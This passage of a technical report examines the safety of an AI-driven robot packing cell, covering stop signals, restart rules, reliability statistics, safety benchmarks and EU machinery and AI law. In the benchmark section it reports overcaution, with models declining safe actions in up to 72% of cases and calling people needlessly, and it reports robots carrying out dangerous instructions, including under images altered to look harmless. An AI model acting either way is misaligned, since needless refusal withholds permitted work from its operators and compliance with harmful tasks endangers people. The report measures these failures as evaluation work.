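This can avoid many needless stops, but it makes camera errors more serious. If the AI misses a worker in a clear image, the safety island may apply its rules correctly and still relax the forklift's protection. Discarding late reports is safe only if the system restores that protection when it has no recent reports. Before relying on the cameras this way, a buyer would need to know how often the system misses people and its total response time, but NVIDIA's introduction gives neither figure.

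### Delayed and lost stop signals

Safety networks let a robot move only while it keeps receiving valid messages, because a stop signal might never arrive. If the messages cease, a timer called a watchdog stops the robot.

Ding and colleagues tested this with a Unitree G1 humanoid. They interrupted communication in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point and stopping the safety controller, and tried each one three times. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. Ding and colleagues haven't yet published results for their light curtain or emergency stop. The computer on the robot that receives the stop signal has no safety rating.

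The stopping time determines where the light curtain has to stand. To calculate the distance, Ding and colleagues multiply the total response time by a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, then add an allowance for how far someone can reach through before the curtain detects them. The allowance is 128 millimetres for a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide. They estimate a worst-case response time of 1.1 seconds, which gives a distance of about 1.9 metres, more than the 1.5-metre width of their workspace.

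That estimate seems to include a wireless delay of about 39 milliseconds, but the watchdog allows up to 192. With the longer delay, the total time is about 1.3 seconds and the distance is about 2.2 metres. The distance would have to be greater if the humanoid could walk towards the curtain.

A shorter watchdog limit lets the curtain be placed closer but causes more needless stops. Suppose the safety controller sends a message every 50 milliseconds, and the network independently loses one in 100. If two missing messages in a row stop the robot, it will stop needlessly about 170 times a day. If it takes four in a row, it will stop needlessly about once every two months. Real wireless losses tend to come in bursts, so the second figure is probably too optimistic.

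### How ER 2 stops and resumes

Parada writes that ER 2 stops for nearby people by triggering "safety tool calls". The stop therefore depends on the camera, the model and the developer's program all working. Google's sample program prompts the model once a second, and a person can walk 1.6 metres between prompts.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 restarts by itself once the area is clear. Many conventional safety systems wouldn't allow this. In Ding and colleagues' cell, a stop stays in force until someone has removed its cause and confirmed this on a control panel. *Robot Safety Basics*, a Microsoft safety guide, similarly requires that putting a safeguard back in place not restart the robot.

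One reason for this rule is that a light curtain detects people only while they are crossing it. Someone who has walked through it and is standing beside the arm no longer interrupts the beam, so an automatic restart could injure them. A person who can see the whole area has to check it before the robot restarts.

Rules for collaborative robots can, however, permit automatic resumption when a safety function continuously monitors the entire shared area. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes another approach, in which a user standing beside the arm can nudge it to resume after a protective stop.

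Safety depends on how the system establishes that the area is clear. ER 2 could overlook someone crouching behind the bench. Models can also fail to resume when they should. In Bajrami and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing to move for up to eight commands after a disconnected camera was working again.

The packing cell could use different rules for different stops.

| Cause of the stop | What may restart the robot |
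|---|---|
| ER 2 paused it, and no safety function reacted | ER 2, if the scanner also finds the area clear |
| A scanner that covers the whole area detected someone | The safety controller, if the risk assessment allows it |
| Someone crossed a light curtain | A person who can see the whole area |
| Emergency stop, collision or dropped load | An authorised person, after an inspection |

### A team stop in the packing cell

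Suppose the supervisor notices a shelf tipping towards the aisle and presses the team stop. The arm is holding a bearing over tray 16, and the mobile robot is approaching with a box of castings. The orchestrator has queued another attempt at a bolt and is waiting for the inventory system to confirm a reservation.

1. **Freeze motion.** The safety controller stops both robots and then informs the orchestrator. It doesn't wait for a reply.
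2. **Hold or lower loads.** The gripper stays closed on the bearing, and the castings rest on the mobile robot. If the arm were holding something too heavy to keep in the air, someone would have to check the space below before lowering it.
3. **Cancel queued retries.** The gate in front of the tools discards the next attempt at the bolt and rejects any movement command from before the stop, even if it arrives later. The retry counts stay as they were. The reservation may already have gone through, so the orchestrator uses its request number to find out.
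4. **Mark shared entries as unverified.** This applies to the bearing, the tray, the castings, the positions of both robots and everything on the tipping shelf. The orchestrator may read these entries but can't base a movement on them.
5. **Inspect.** Staff secure the shelf and look for damage and fallen parts. They take new pictures, weigh the tray and confirm each entry or correct it.
6. **Restart by explicit permission.** Everyone leaves the robots' reach. An authorised person then resets the stop, which makes movement possible but doesn't start it. A separate command sends the mobile robot slowly out of the aisle, and another starts the arm once the orchestrator has made a new plan.

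If several people are working in the cell, each should carry a key needed to restart the robots. Otherwise, one person could restart them while another is still behind a shelf.

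## How much evidence shows that a robot team is reliable enough?

A robot team that stops and restarts safely can still pack trays badly. Before a company leaves one supervisor in charge of the packing cell, it needs to know how often trays come out wrong and how much human work it takes to get them right. A single success rate rarely shows either, because it depends on what the company counts as a success.

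### One shift, four success rates

Suppose the cell handles 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift. The arm places 900 correctly on the first attempt and another 60 after retrying without help. The supervisor steps in for 30 more, fixes 25 of them and gives up on 5. The last 10 are silent failures, which the system records as packed.

| What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Correct on the first attempt | 90% |
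| Correct without human help, including retries | 96% |
| Correct in the end, including human help | 98.5% |
| Recorded as packed | 99.5% |

The bottom figure is the easiest to obtain because it comes directly from the log, but it counts every silent failure as a success. To find those failures, someone has to check a random sample of finished trays by hand.

A high success rate after retries can hide how often an arm fails on its first attempt. By the earlier retry calculation, an arm that succeeds on 80% of attempts reaches 96% with one retry, if the attempts are independent. It still fails one first attempt in five, and each failure takes time and may damage a part.

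Human help can be even harder to see. A technician might straighten the parts in a bin before the shift, throw out oily bearings or reset the tray between trials. This work improves the robot's results but isn't recorded as an intervention. A trial report should therefore list everything people did in the cell, including before the robot started.

Three other measures describe the cost of failures.

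| Measure | Example from the shift | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | 30 in 8 hours, or 3.75 | It falls if the robot works slowly or nobody answers its requests |
| Harm per hour | 2 cracked castings in 8 hours, or 0.25 | It falls if the robot stands idle |
| Recovery time, from the failure until normal work resumes | Median 20 seconds, longest 25 minutes | An average hides the long stoppages |

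The company should count injuries separately from damaged parts, because a total that adds a crushed finger to a cracked casting is useless. It should also report harm per 1,000 parts, not only per hour. If the arm took twice as long over each part but cracked the same share of them, harm per hour would halve even though the arm was just as likely to crack each part.

### The Mercedes-Benz pilot

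In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for humanoid robots doing much the same job as the packing cell. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot with Apptronik's Apollo 2 on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots did "kitting", which meant taking metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placing them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. They ran on Gemini Robotics 2.5, the company's newest action model, together with a reasoning model that followed the workflow. (UA.News writes that the robots "assembled" components, but the accounts of kitting are more detailed.)

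Work on a live production line is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. But the press reports don't give the number of trials or interventions, or explain what counted as a success. If the 96% came from 24 successes in 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to nearly 100%. If it came from 960 in 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the robot can correct deviations without human help, so the figure may also include tasks that succeeded only after a retry.

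For a factory, the meaning of 96% depends on whether it is the rate per pick or per tray. At 96% per pick, a shift of 1,000 picks leaves 40 exceptions. At two minutes each, a person would spend 80 minutes of the shift on them. If the robot's checks missed one failure in six, as RoboMonitor did in its real cell, about seven of the 40 would go unnoticed. A tray of six parts would be correct only 78% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. If 96% is the rate for whole trays of six, the rate per pick is about 99.3%, and 1,000 picks leave only about seven exceptions.

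The pilot also doesn't show how well the robots would do at other jobs. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the models improved markedly during a few weeks of further training, then lost little performance in the factory. Humanoid Guide gives Google's figures for the previous model on an Apollo robot doing general pick-up tasks, which were 76.3% from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. The 96% figure is probably higher because the model is better and the task is narrower. UA.News reports Parada as saying that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of abilities. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expects the remaining 4% to be difficult to achieve.

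### The rule of three

Suppose a company wants evidence that its robot arm fails less than once in 10,000 picks. Even a long run without failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because an arm with a higher failure rate could also complete that run by chance.

If each pick fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* picks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, *n* picks without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

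| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% (the rule gives 15%) |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

At 1,000 picks a shift, the company would need 30 shifts without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 picks. Good robots can fail this test. An arm that fails once in 100,000 picks, ten times better than the target, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 picks.

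A perfect test record across several tasks is weaker evidence about each task than about all of them together. Robots trained with RL-100, a method that uses human demonstrations and then trial and error, completed all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks. That makes an overall failure rate above 0.3% implausible. But each task had only 125 episodes on average, so the failure rate on any one of them could be as high as about 2.4%.

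The rule also applies to operating time. A robot using RL-100 ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing. Dividing three by seven gives 0.43 failures an hour, so the record is compatible with an average of one failure about every two hours and twenty minutes.

For serious harm, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Showing that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without an injury. One robot would need 34 years of continuous work, and 100 robots would need about four months. The emergency stop in the Siemens reference design has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, and confirming that by trial would take about 400 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers therefore calculate such failure rates from data on the components, which they can do for two electrical switches but not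 yet for an orchestrator.

### When 30,000 trials count as 30

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the robot will do later. Thousands of picks from the same bin under the same lamp are poor evidence of how reliably the robot will pick from other bins or under other lamps.

Suppose low winter sun makes the camera misjudge the slots on one day in 50. A trial of 30 daily shifts has a 55% chance of including no such day, however many picks the arm makes per shift. For anything that changes from day to day, the company has 30 independent observations, not 30,000. Even if all 30 days pass without a problem, as many as one day in ten could plausibly be bad.

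Spreading the same 30,000 picks over 50 cells would cover more buildings, lamps and batches of parts, but each cell would do less than a day's work. That is too short to reveal a fault that builds up over weeks, such as a wearing gripper pad. The trial therefore needs to cover many places and run for a long period in at least some of them. It also needs repeating after an update to the orchestrator or action model, at least for the kinds of failure that the update could affect.

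### Finishing a task safely

A robot can cause harm while completing a task, as the simulated damage tests of household robots showed earlier. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is among current action models. The researchers ran 24 models on two standard sets of simulated tasks, one on a tabletop and one in a kitchen, and checked each run against eight kinds of limit. For example, the robot must not press on anything with more than 200 newtons of force, push a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, or tilt what it is carrying more than 15 degrees. The software drops a limit when the task requires breaking it, such as tilting a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

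Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but they broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of runs. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke a limit. The most successful model was often not the safest. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B, an older model, but it stayed within every limit in only 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

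These figures don't measure injuries, because the scenes contain no people and nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres is usually harmless. Fan and colleagues therefore also score how far each run went beyond its limits. On their scale, a contact of 201 newtons scores almost 0, one of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and one of 400 newtons or more scores 1. A buyer should ask both how often runs exceed their limits and by how much, since rare violations can be severe.

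*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) adds a measure of how long a robot is exposed to risk, which helps to distinguish a robot that anticipated a hazard from one that avoided it by luck. In that benchmark, weaker models tended to fail more dangerously, so a low success rate does not mean that a model is cautious.

Most simulations also leave out the time a model takes to decide. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight general models guide an agent through a simulated city with moving pedestrians and vehicles. Each model guided the agent along 36 routes at three levels of crowding. The agents reached their destination in 94.4% of runs, but only 0.7% of runs were completed without a collision, a traffic violation or contact with a hazard such as an oil patch.

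The team then compared the most crowded scenes with and without a pause while the model was deciding.

| Measure | World paused | World keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |

About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was still deciding. Giving the models more time to reason raised collisions to 62.0 per run and hardly changed how often they arrived.

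The 0.7% is a poor forecast for real robots. In many of the collisions, something moved into an agent that was waiting for its next instruction, and a real pedestrian would often step around it. The models also ran without a safety scanner or fast local controller. Comparing the two columns is more useful because it shows that a test can miss most of the danger if it pauses the surroundings while a model computes its next action. In a trial of the packing cell, people and carts should keep moving while the orchestrator computes its next step.

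### Choosing the right response

The orchestrator has to decide whether a robot should act before it moves. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision on 1,632 examples built from computer-generated video, some with a single image and others with a sequence. For each example, the model chose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with safeguards, recover from a failure alone or call a person. The single-image examples included only the first four responses. To score, the model also had to identify the risk and propose a workable next action.

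The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 56.1% of the single-image decisions and 61.5% of the sequences completely right. Most of its errors about whether to proceed were cautious. On single images, it held back in 49.2% of the cases where it could safely have gone ahead, and went ahead in 4.6% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question or a safeguard.

Training can make models even more cautious. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples, which improved both models' overall scores. In the sequences, neither model then proceeded when it shouldn't have, but both held back in 71.9% of the cases where proceeding was safe. They also called a person when they could still have recovered alone. An overall score would hide this change, but a supervisor of eight robots would soon notice the unnecessary pauses and calls.

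*EmbodiSafety* measures judgement from pictures, and no robot moved in its tests. Another model graded most of the answers, although it agreed with human graders about 93% of the time on a sample. Google's ASIMOV-Agentic covers similar topics, but the company has announced it without a score.

Robocurve, a company that builds independent robot tests, ran its RoboHarm test on real robot arms. It gave each of three models five dangerous instructions, such as putting a power bank in water, 20 times each. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 of its 100 instructions, all on a task with a baby doll, and GPT-6 Astra refused 2.

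The results also show why a failed attempt shouldn't count as safe behaviour. MolmoAct2, an action model from the research institute Ai2, completed only 6 of the 71 dangerous tasks it attempted, while Astra completed 60 of 97. MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words, so its low completion rate reflects a lack of skill, and a more capable version might complete more. Hardware faults can also make a model look safer than it is. The arm overheated in 25 of the 300 trials, and Robocurve scored 22 of those as failed attempts.

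Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out that RoboHarm used a single wording for each instruction. Fable refused the doll task all 20 times, but by the rule of three it could still comply up to about 15% of the time with the same wording. Other wordings could give quite different results.

ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) describes a later test called RoboSpoof. Models tried to carry out dangerous instructions in 27% of trials with normal camera images, 88% with blurred images and 97% with images altered to look harmless. A trial of the packing cell should therefore include runs with a dirty camera lens.

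### Causing faults in a robot team on purpose

None of these safety tests covers a team. Each tests one model by having it control one robot or one pair of arms, or by showing it pictures. The reports on the Mercedes-Benz pilot don't describe robots handing work to one another either. The closest precedents are tests in which He and colleagues put an object out of one robot's reach and Tan and colleagues took a robot offline in a mock setting.

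Robots that work as a team also need to be tested together, because separate tests don't cover the handoffs between them. If the arm and the mobile robot each do their part correctly 99% of the time but their handoffs work only 97% of the time, the team succeeds about 95% of the time, and handoffs are its largest weakness.

Waiting for faults to occur naturally would take too long. If a mobile robot breaks down mid-task once a month, it would take 25 years to see 300 breakdowns. Engineers can instead cause the faults themselves, a method called fault injection.

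| Fault | How to cause it | What the team should do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated entry | Move a bearing without telling the system | Look again before reaching, then correct the record | The arm grasps at empty space, or the false entry remains |
| Lost reply | Let the inventory system make a reservation, then block its answer | Repeat the request with the same number | Two reserved bearings |
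| Failed robot | Switch off the mobile robot's wheels but leave its radio on | Reassign its work and keep clear of it | It keeps its tasks, or another robot runs into it |
| Absent supervisor | Leave every request unanswered for 30 minutes | Continue with unaffected trays and hold the rest in a safe state | A robot treats silence as approval |

The timing of a fault matters as much as the fault itself. A mobile robot that fails in an empty aisle is a mild test, while one that fails halfway through a handoff may leave a part that neither robot is responsible for. The engineers should trigger faults at random moments and at some chosen because they are bad times to fail, using cheap parts and keeping people out of the robots' reach. They should also run the cell without faults for comparison. Afterwards, someone who hasn't seen the log should count the parts in every tray, because the log may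 contain the errors the test is meant to find.

If the robots handle a fault correctly in all 300 trials, the rule of three puts the highest plausible failure rate at 1% for the faults and timings tested. The company still has to estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary work. The packing cell loses about two inventory replies a day, so if it mishandles fewer than 1% of them, it will make fewer than one such error every 50 days on average. A 1% failure rate would be far too high for a fault that could injure someone.

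Testing all four faults this way takes 1,200 injections. At five minutes each, that is 100 hours, but the total will be higher because the supervisor's absence lasts half an hour. Faults can also coincide, and four faults make six possible pairs. Pairs that include an absent supervisor should have priority because most of the cell's recovery plans end with calling a person. If the mobile robot fails during the supervisor's lunch break, the arm may have to hold the next part safely until someone comes back.

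## What do safety standards and laws require?

European law requires a risk assessment before a company sells a machine or puts it into service. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the risks and decides how to reduce them, and can use the results of fault tests to support the assessment. The law also sets some specific requirements for robots that learn or travel by themselves, and technical standards supply much of the detail.

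### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive, but companies may keep selling products that were already on the market under that directive.

Machines that are arranged and controlled to work as a whole count as one machine. The packing cell probably fits this definition because the arm and the mobile robot follow one plan. Its manufacturer must therefore assess the risks of each robot and the risks from their interaction.

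Several of the general requirements apply to failures described earlier:

- Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- If the network connection fails, the robot must not drop what it is holding or start unexpectedly.
- A stop control must also be able to stop related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous.
- The design must reduce strain on operators, including by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

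These requirements are mandatory, but where current technology can't fully meet one, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

### Self-evolving behaviour

Further rules cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The risk assessment must include hazards from intended changes in its behaviour after sale.

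If a self-evolving system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer can't certify it alone. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, has to take part.

Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, and that the term may cover more than many engineers assume. A robot that keeps training on its own attempts clearly fits, but it is less clear whether the term covers a model that learned from data and no longer changes once installed. In the packing cell, this would matter most for an AI camera that slows the arm when someone approaches. It would not affect a conventional laser scanner with fixed logic.

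### Records of safety decisions and software changes

The Machinery Regulation requires two kinds of record.

| What the machine must record | How long the record must last |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years from the upload |
| Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, if the machine is self-evolving | One year from collection |

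Both records serve only to show a national authority that the machine complies, if the authority asks for them and gives its reasons. They would cover a safety system's decision to slow the arm, but not the orchestrator's decision that tray 14 was complete. The decision log recommended earlier goes well beyond this legal minimum, so a company that wants one for accident investigations has to set it up separately.

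The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or settings and be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.

### Supervising a mobile robot remotely

For autonomous mobile machines, the Regulation describes a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information and give limited orders remotely. Where relevant, this function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation and movement, and alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need their intervention. The robot must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

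The supervisor may use it only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. To do so, they must be able to see the robot's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the robot's protective devices must be working. On a strict reading, this doesn't let the supervisor change the robot's goal, so a new goal would have to go through the ordinary task system.

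These rules apply to the packing cell's mobile robot but not to the fixed arm. They set no limit on how many robots one person may supervise. They describe the surveillance as "non permanent", so they don't clearly require someone to be at the screen during the supervisor's lunch break. The robot's own control system must always perform the safety functions, even when a person has ordered the movement.

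### When a robot's AI counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for purposes such as convenience, automation or quality control no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

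| AI system | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success detector for trays | Probably not | It checks quality, and a missing bearing endangers nobody in the cell |
| Orchestrator that plans the packing | Probably not, if the separate safety functions work whatever it does | A bad plan can spoil a tray, but the scanner still protects people |
| Orchestrator that decides when a heavy load can be lowered | Probably | A wrong decision could crush someone's foot |
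| AI camera that slows the arm near people | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent injury |

The camera would also be high-risk if it counted as self-evolving, because a notified body would then have to assess it.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after sale. Under Article 19, the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

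Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Besides being able to stop it safely, they must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and override its output. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust automated output too much.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. Articles 12 and 14 will therefore not apply directly to high-risk AI in a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those articles.

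| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to certain listed uses, including some in employment (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI in products (previously 2 August 2027), and the new machinery requirements must apply by this date |

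For up to 18 months, machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour but not the additional AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect of the change will depend on exactly what the Commission writes.

The legal text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the articles that the Commission must reflect in the new rules, including those on logging, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent, trained people. The new rules may therefore require a machine that people can supervise without requiring the employer to assign someone who has the time and training to do it. That duty would have to come from worker-protection law.

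The AI Act could still apply directly to part of the packing cell's software. If the company used AI to evaluate its supervisors' performance, that use could be high-risk as an employment system, and Articles 12, 14 and 26 would then apply from December 2027.

### ISO 10218 and ISO 25785-1

Standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are voluntary. But if the EU lists a standard as "harmonised", authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. EUROGIP reports that there were no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation as of August 2026. Until there are, makers of high-risk AI can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act, where those are available. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the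 state of science and technology to avoid liability.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the parts it handles and the layout of the cell. The 2025 edition incorporates ISO's previously separate guidance on robots that work close to people and adds cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety.

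According to BSI, the UK's national standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 10218 would apply to the packing arm, while the mobile robot might come under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, says a second part, on integrating these robots into applications, will follow separately. That part would be especially useful to the packing company, whose main integration problem is getting an arm and a mobile robot to work together safely.

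ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which means experts are still reviewing the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication is due in 2028 but could slip. Until the standard is published, makers of humanoids have to justify their own answers to problems such as what the robot should do when it loses power.

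### The United States and China

The US has no federal workplace safety standard specifically for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. General rules on guarding machines and isolating their power during maintenance also apply. For example, if a technician has to reach into a robotic packing arm to repair it, the employer generally has to make sure that the arm can't start.

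The US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, but inspectors can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. These duties fall on employers, so the Act does not make a model supplier responsible for the packing company's workers. An injured worker might still be able to sue the supplier under state product-liability law.

China's industry ministry issued guidance on humanoid robots in 2023. The guidance sets goals for the industry and calls for technical standards, but it is a development plan and doesn't impose safety requirements on companies that use the robots.

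### Who is responsible for the packing cell?

Under European law, a company's duties depend on its role, and one company can have several roles. The table assumes that an integrator builds the cell from bought parts and sells it to the packing company.

| Company | Main duties under EU law |
|---|---|
| Model supplier | Few under the Machinery Regulation, unless it sells software separately as a safety component |
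| Robot maker | For a complete machine, assess and declare its conformity. For an arm that can't yet do a specific job, supply assembly instructions and a more limited declaration |
| Integrator | Assess the whole cell, including how the robots interact, prepare the technical file and apply the CE mark, which indicates that the cell complies |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, train staff and control workplace risks |

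If the packing company builds the cell for its own use, it takes on the integrator's duties as well.

The AI Act requires suppliers to share information with companies that build high-risk systems, but the Omnibus leaves that rule out of the provisions that apply to machinery. If the orchestrator is a general-purpose model, the Act also requires its supplier to document its abilities and limits for companies that build on it. The integrator has to get anything more, such as notice before an update, written into the contract. If the supplier forbids safety-critical uses, as Google does for ER 2, the integrator also has little basis for relying on the model to protect people.

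### When a model update changes the robot

The Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which can be purely digital. Whoever makes the change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. A change is substantial only if all three of these conditions apply:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
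3. The extra risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Here is how four updates to the packing cell's orchestrator might be classified.

| Effect of the update | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The arm packs the bolts before the bearing | No, because the risk is the same |
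| The system misses more empty slots | No, if the missing parts endanger nobody |
| The mobile robot takes a new route past a workbench, and engineers must add a scanner to the safety system | Yes, unless the manufacturer had planned for it |
| The arm reaches towards people more often, and lowering its existing speed limit is enough | Probably not, because it needs no new protective device |

The last update makes the cell more dangerous until someone changes the speed limit, but it probably wouldn't trigger a new assessment. Worker-protection law would still require the employer to control the risk.

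It can also be unclear who made the change. When Google retired ER 1.6, its customers had to enter a new model's name in their code, so a customer arguably made the modification. If a supplier replaced a cloud model without changing its name, nobody at the packing company would have done anything. The Regulation places the duty on the person who "carries out" the modification, and it isn't clear who that would be in such a case.

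The safest approach is for the integrator to define in advance which updates its assessment covers, such as those that keep the robots within the same limits on speed, route and force. The separate safety controller should enforce those limits. Any update that needs wider limits would require a new review before installation.

### What the rules leave to the risk assessment

Most of the specific requirements apply to a single machine or to several machines that work as a whole. Fifty separate packing cells running the same model probably don't count as one machine, so the rule on interactions wouldn't clearly cover a fault that stops them all.

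| Problem | Closest requirement in the Machinery Regulation | What the manufacturer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| False or outdated shared entries | Logic errors must not create hazards | When an entry expires, and who may change it |
| Repeated attempts | The robot must stay within its task and movement space | How many attempts to allow, and with how much force |
| Updates to a whole fleet | Machines must log new versions of safety software | How many robots to update at once |
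| Many robots per supervisor | The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view | How many robots one person can handle |

The law mainly addresses injury, so it may not cover these problems when they result only in wrong trays. Standards could fill some of the gaps. ISO has a working group on communication between industrial mobile robots, though a common message format wouldn't by itself show whether a message was true.

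### General duties or specific rules?

Supporters of general duties can argue that the law already covers these hazards. A manufacturer must reduce all relevant risks, so if a robot's third attempt could crush someone's hand, the manufacturer has to prevent it even though no law mentions retries. A legal limit of three attempts might suit fitting a bearing but be too strict for folding a towel and too lenient for handling a glass bottle. General duties would also last longer than specific limits, which lawmakers would struggle to update as models change every few months.

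The case for specific rules is that manufacturers can reduce only the risks they think of. Waymo's confirmation checks, for example, became a problem only when many cars sent requests for help at once. Without a rule or standard, two integrators can make very different assumptions about how often a scene record is wrong, and an inspector has no agreed test for comparing them. A company that tests its updates on one cell first also bears costs that a less careful competitor avoids.

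A rule can require a limit without fixing its value. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if they receive no valid signal "within a specified time". The manufacturer chooses the time and must justify it. A standard for robot teams could similarly require a limit on retries, an expiry time for shared entries and a maximum number of robots per update, with evidence for each figure. The packing company could then allow three attempts at a bearing and one at a glass bottle, and an inspector could check those limits.
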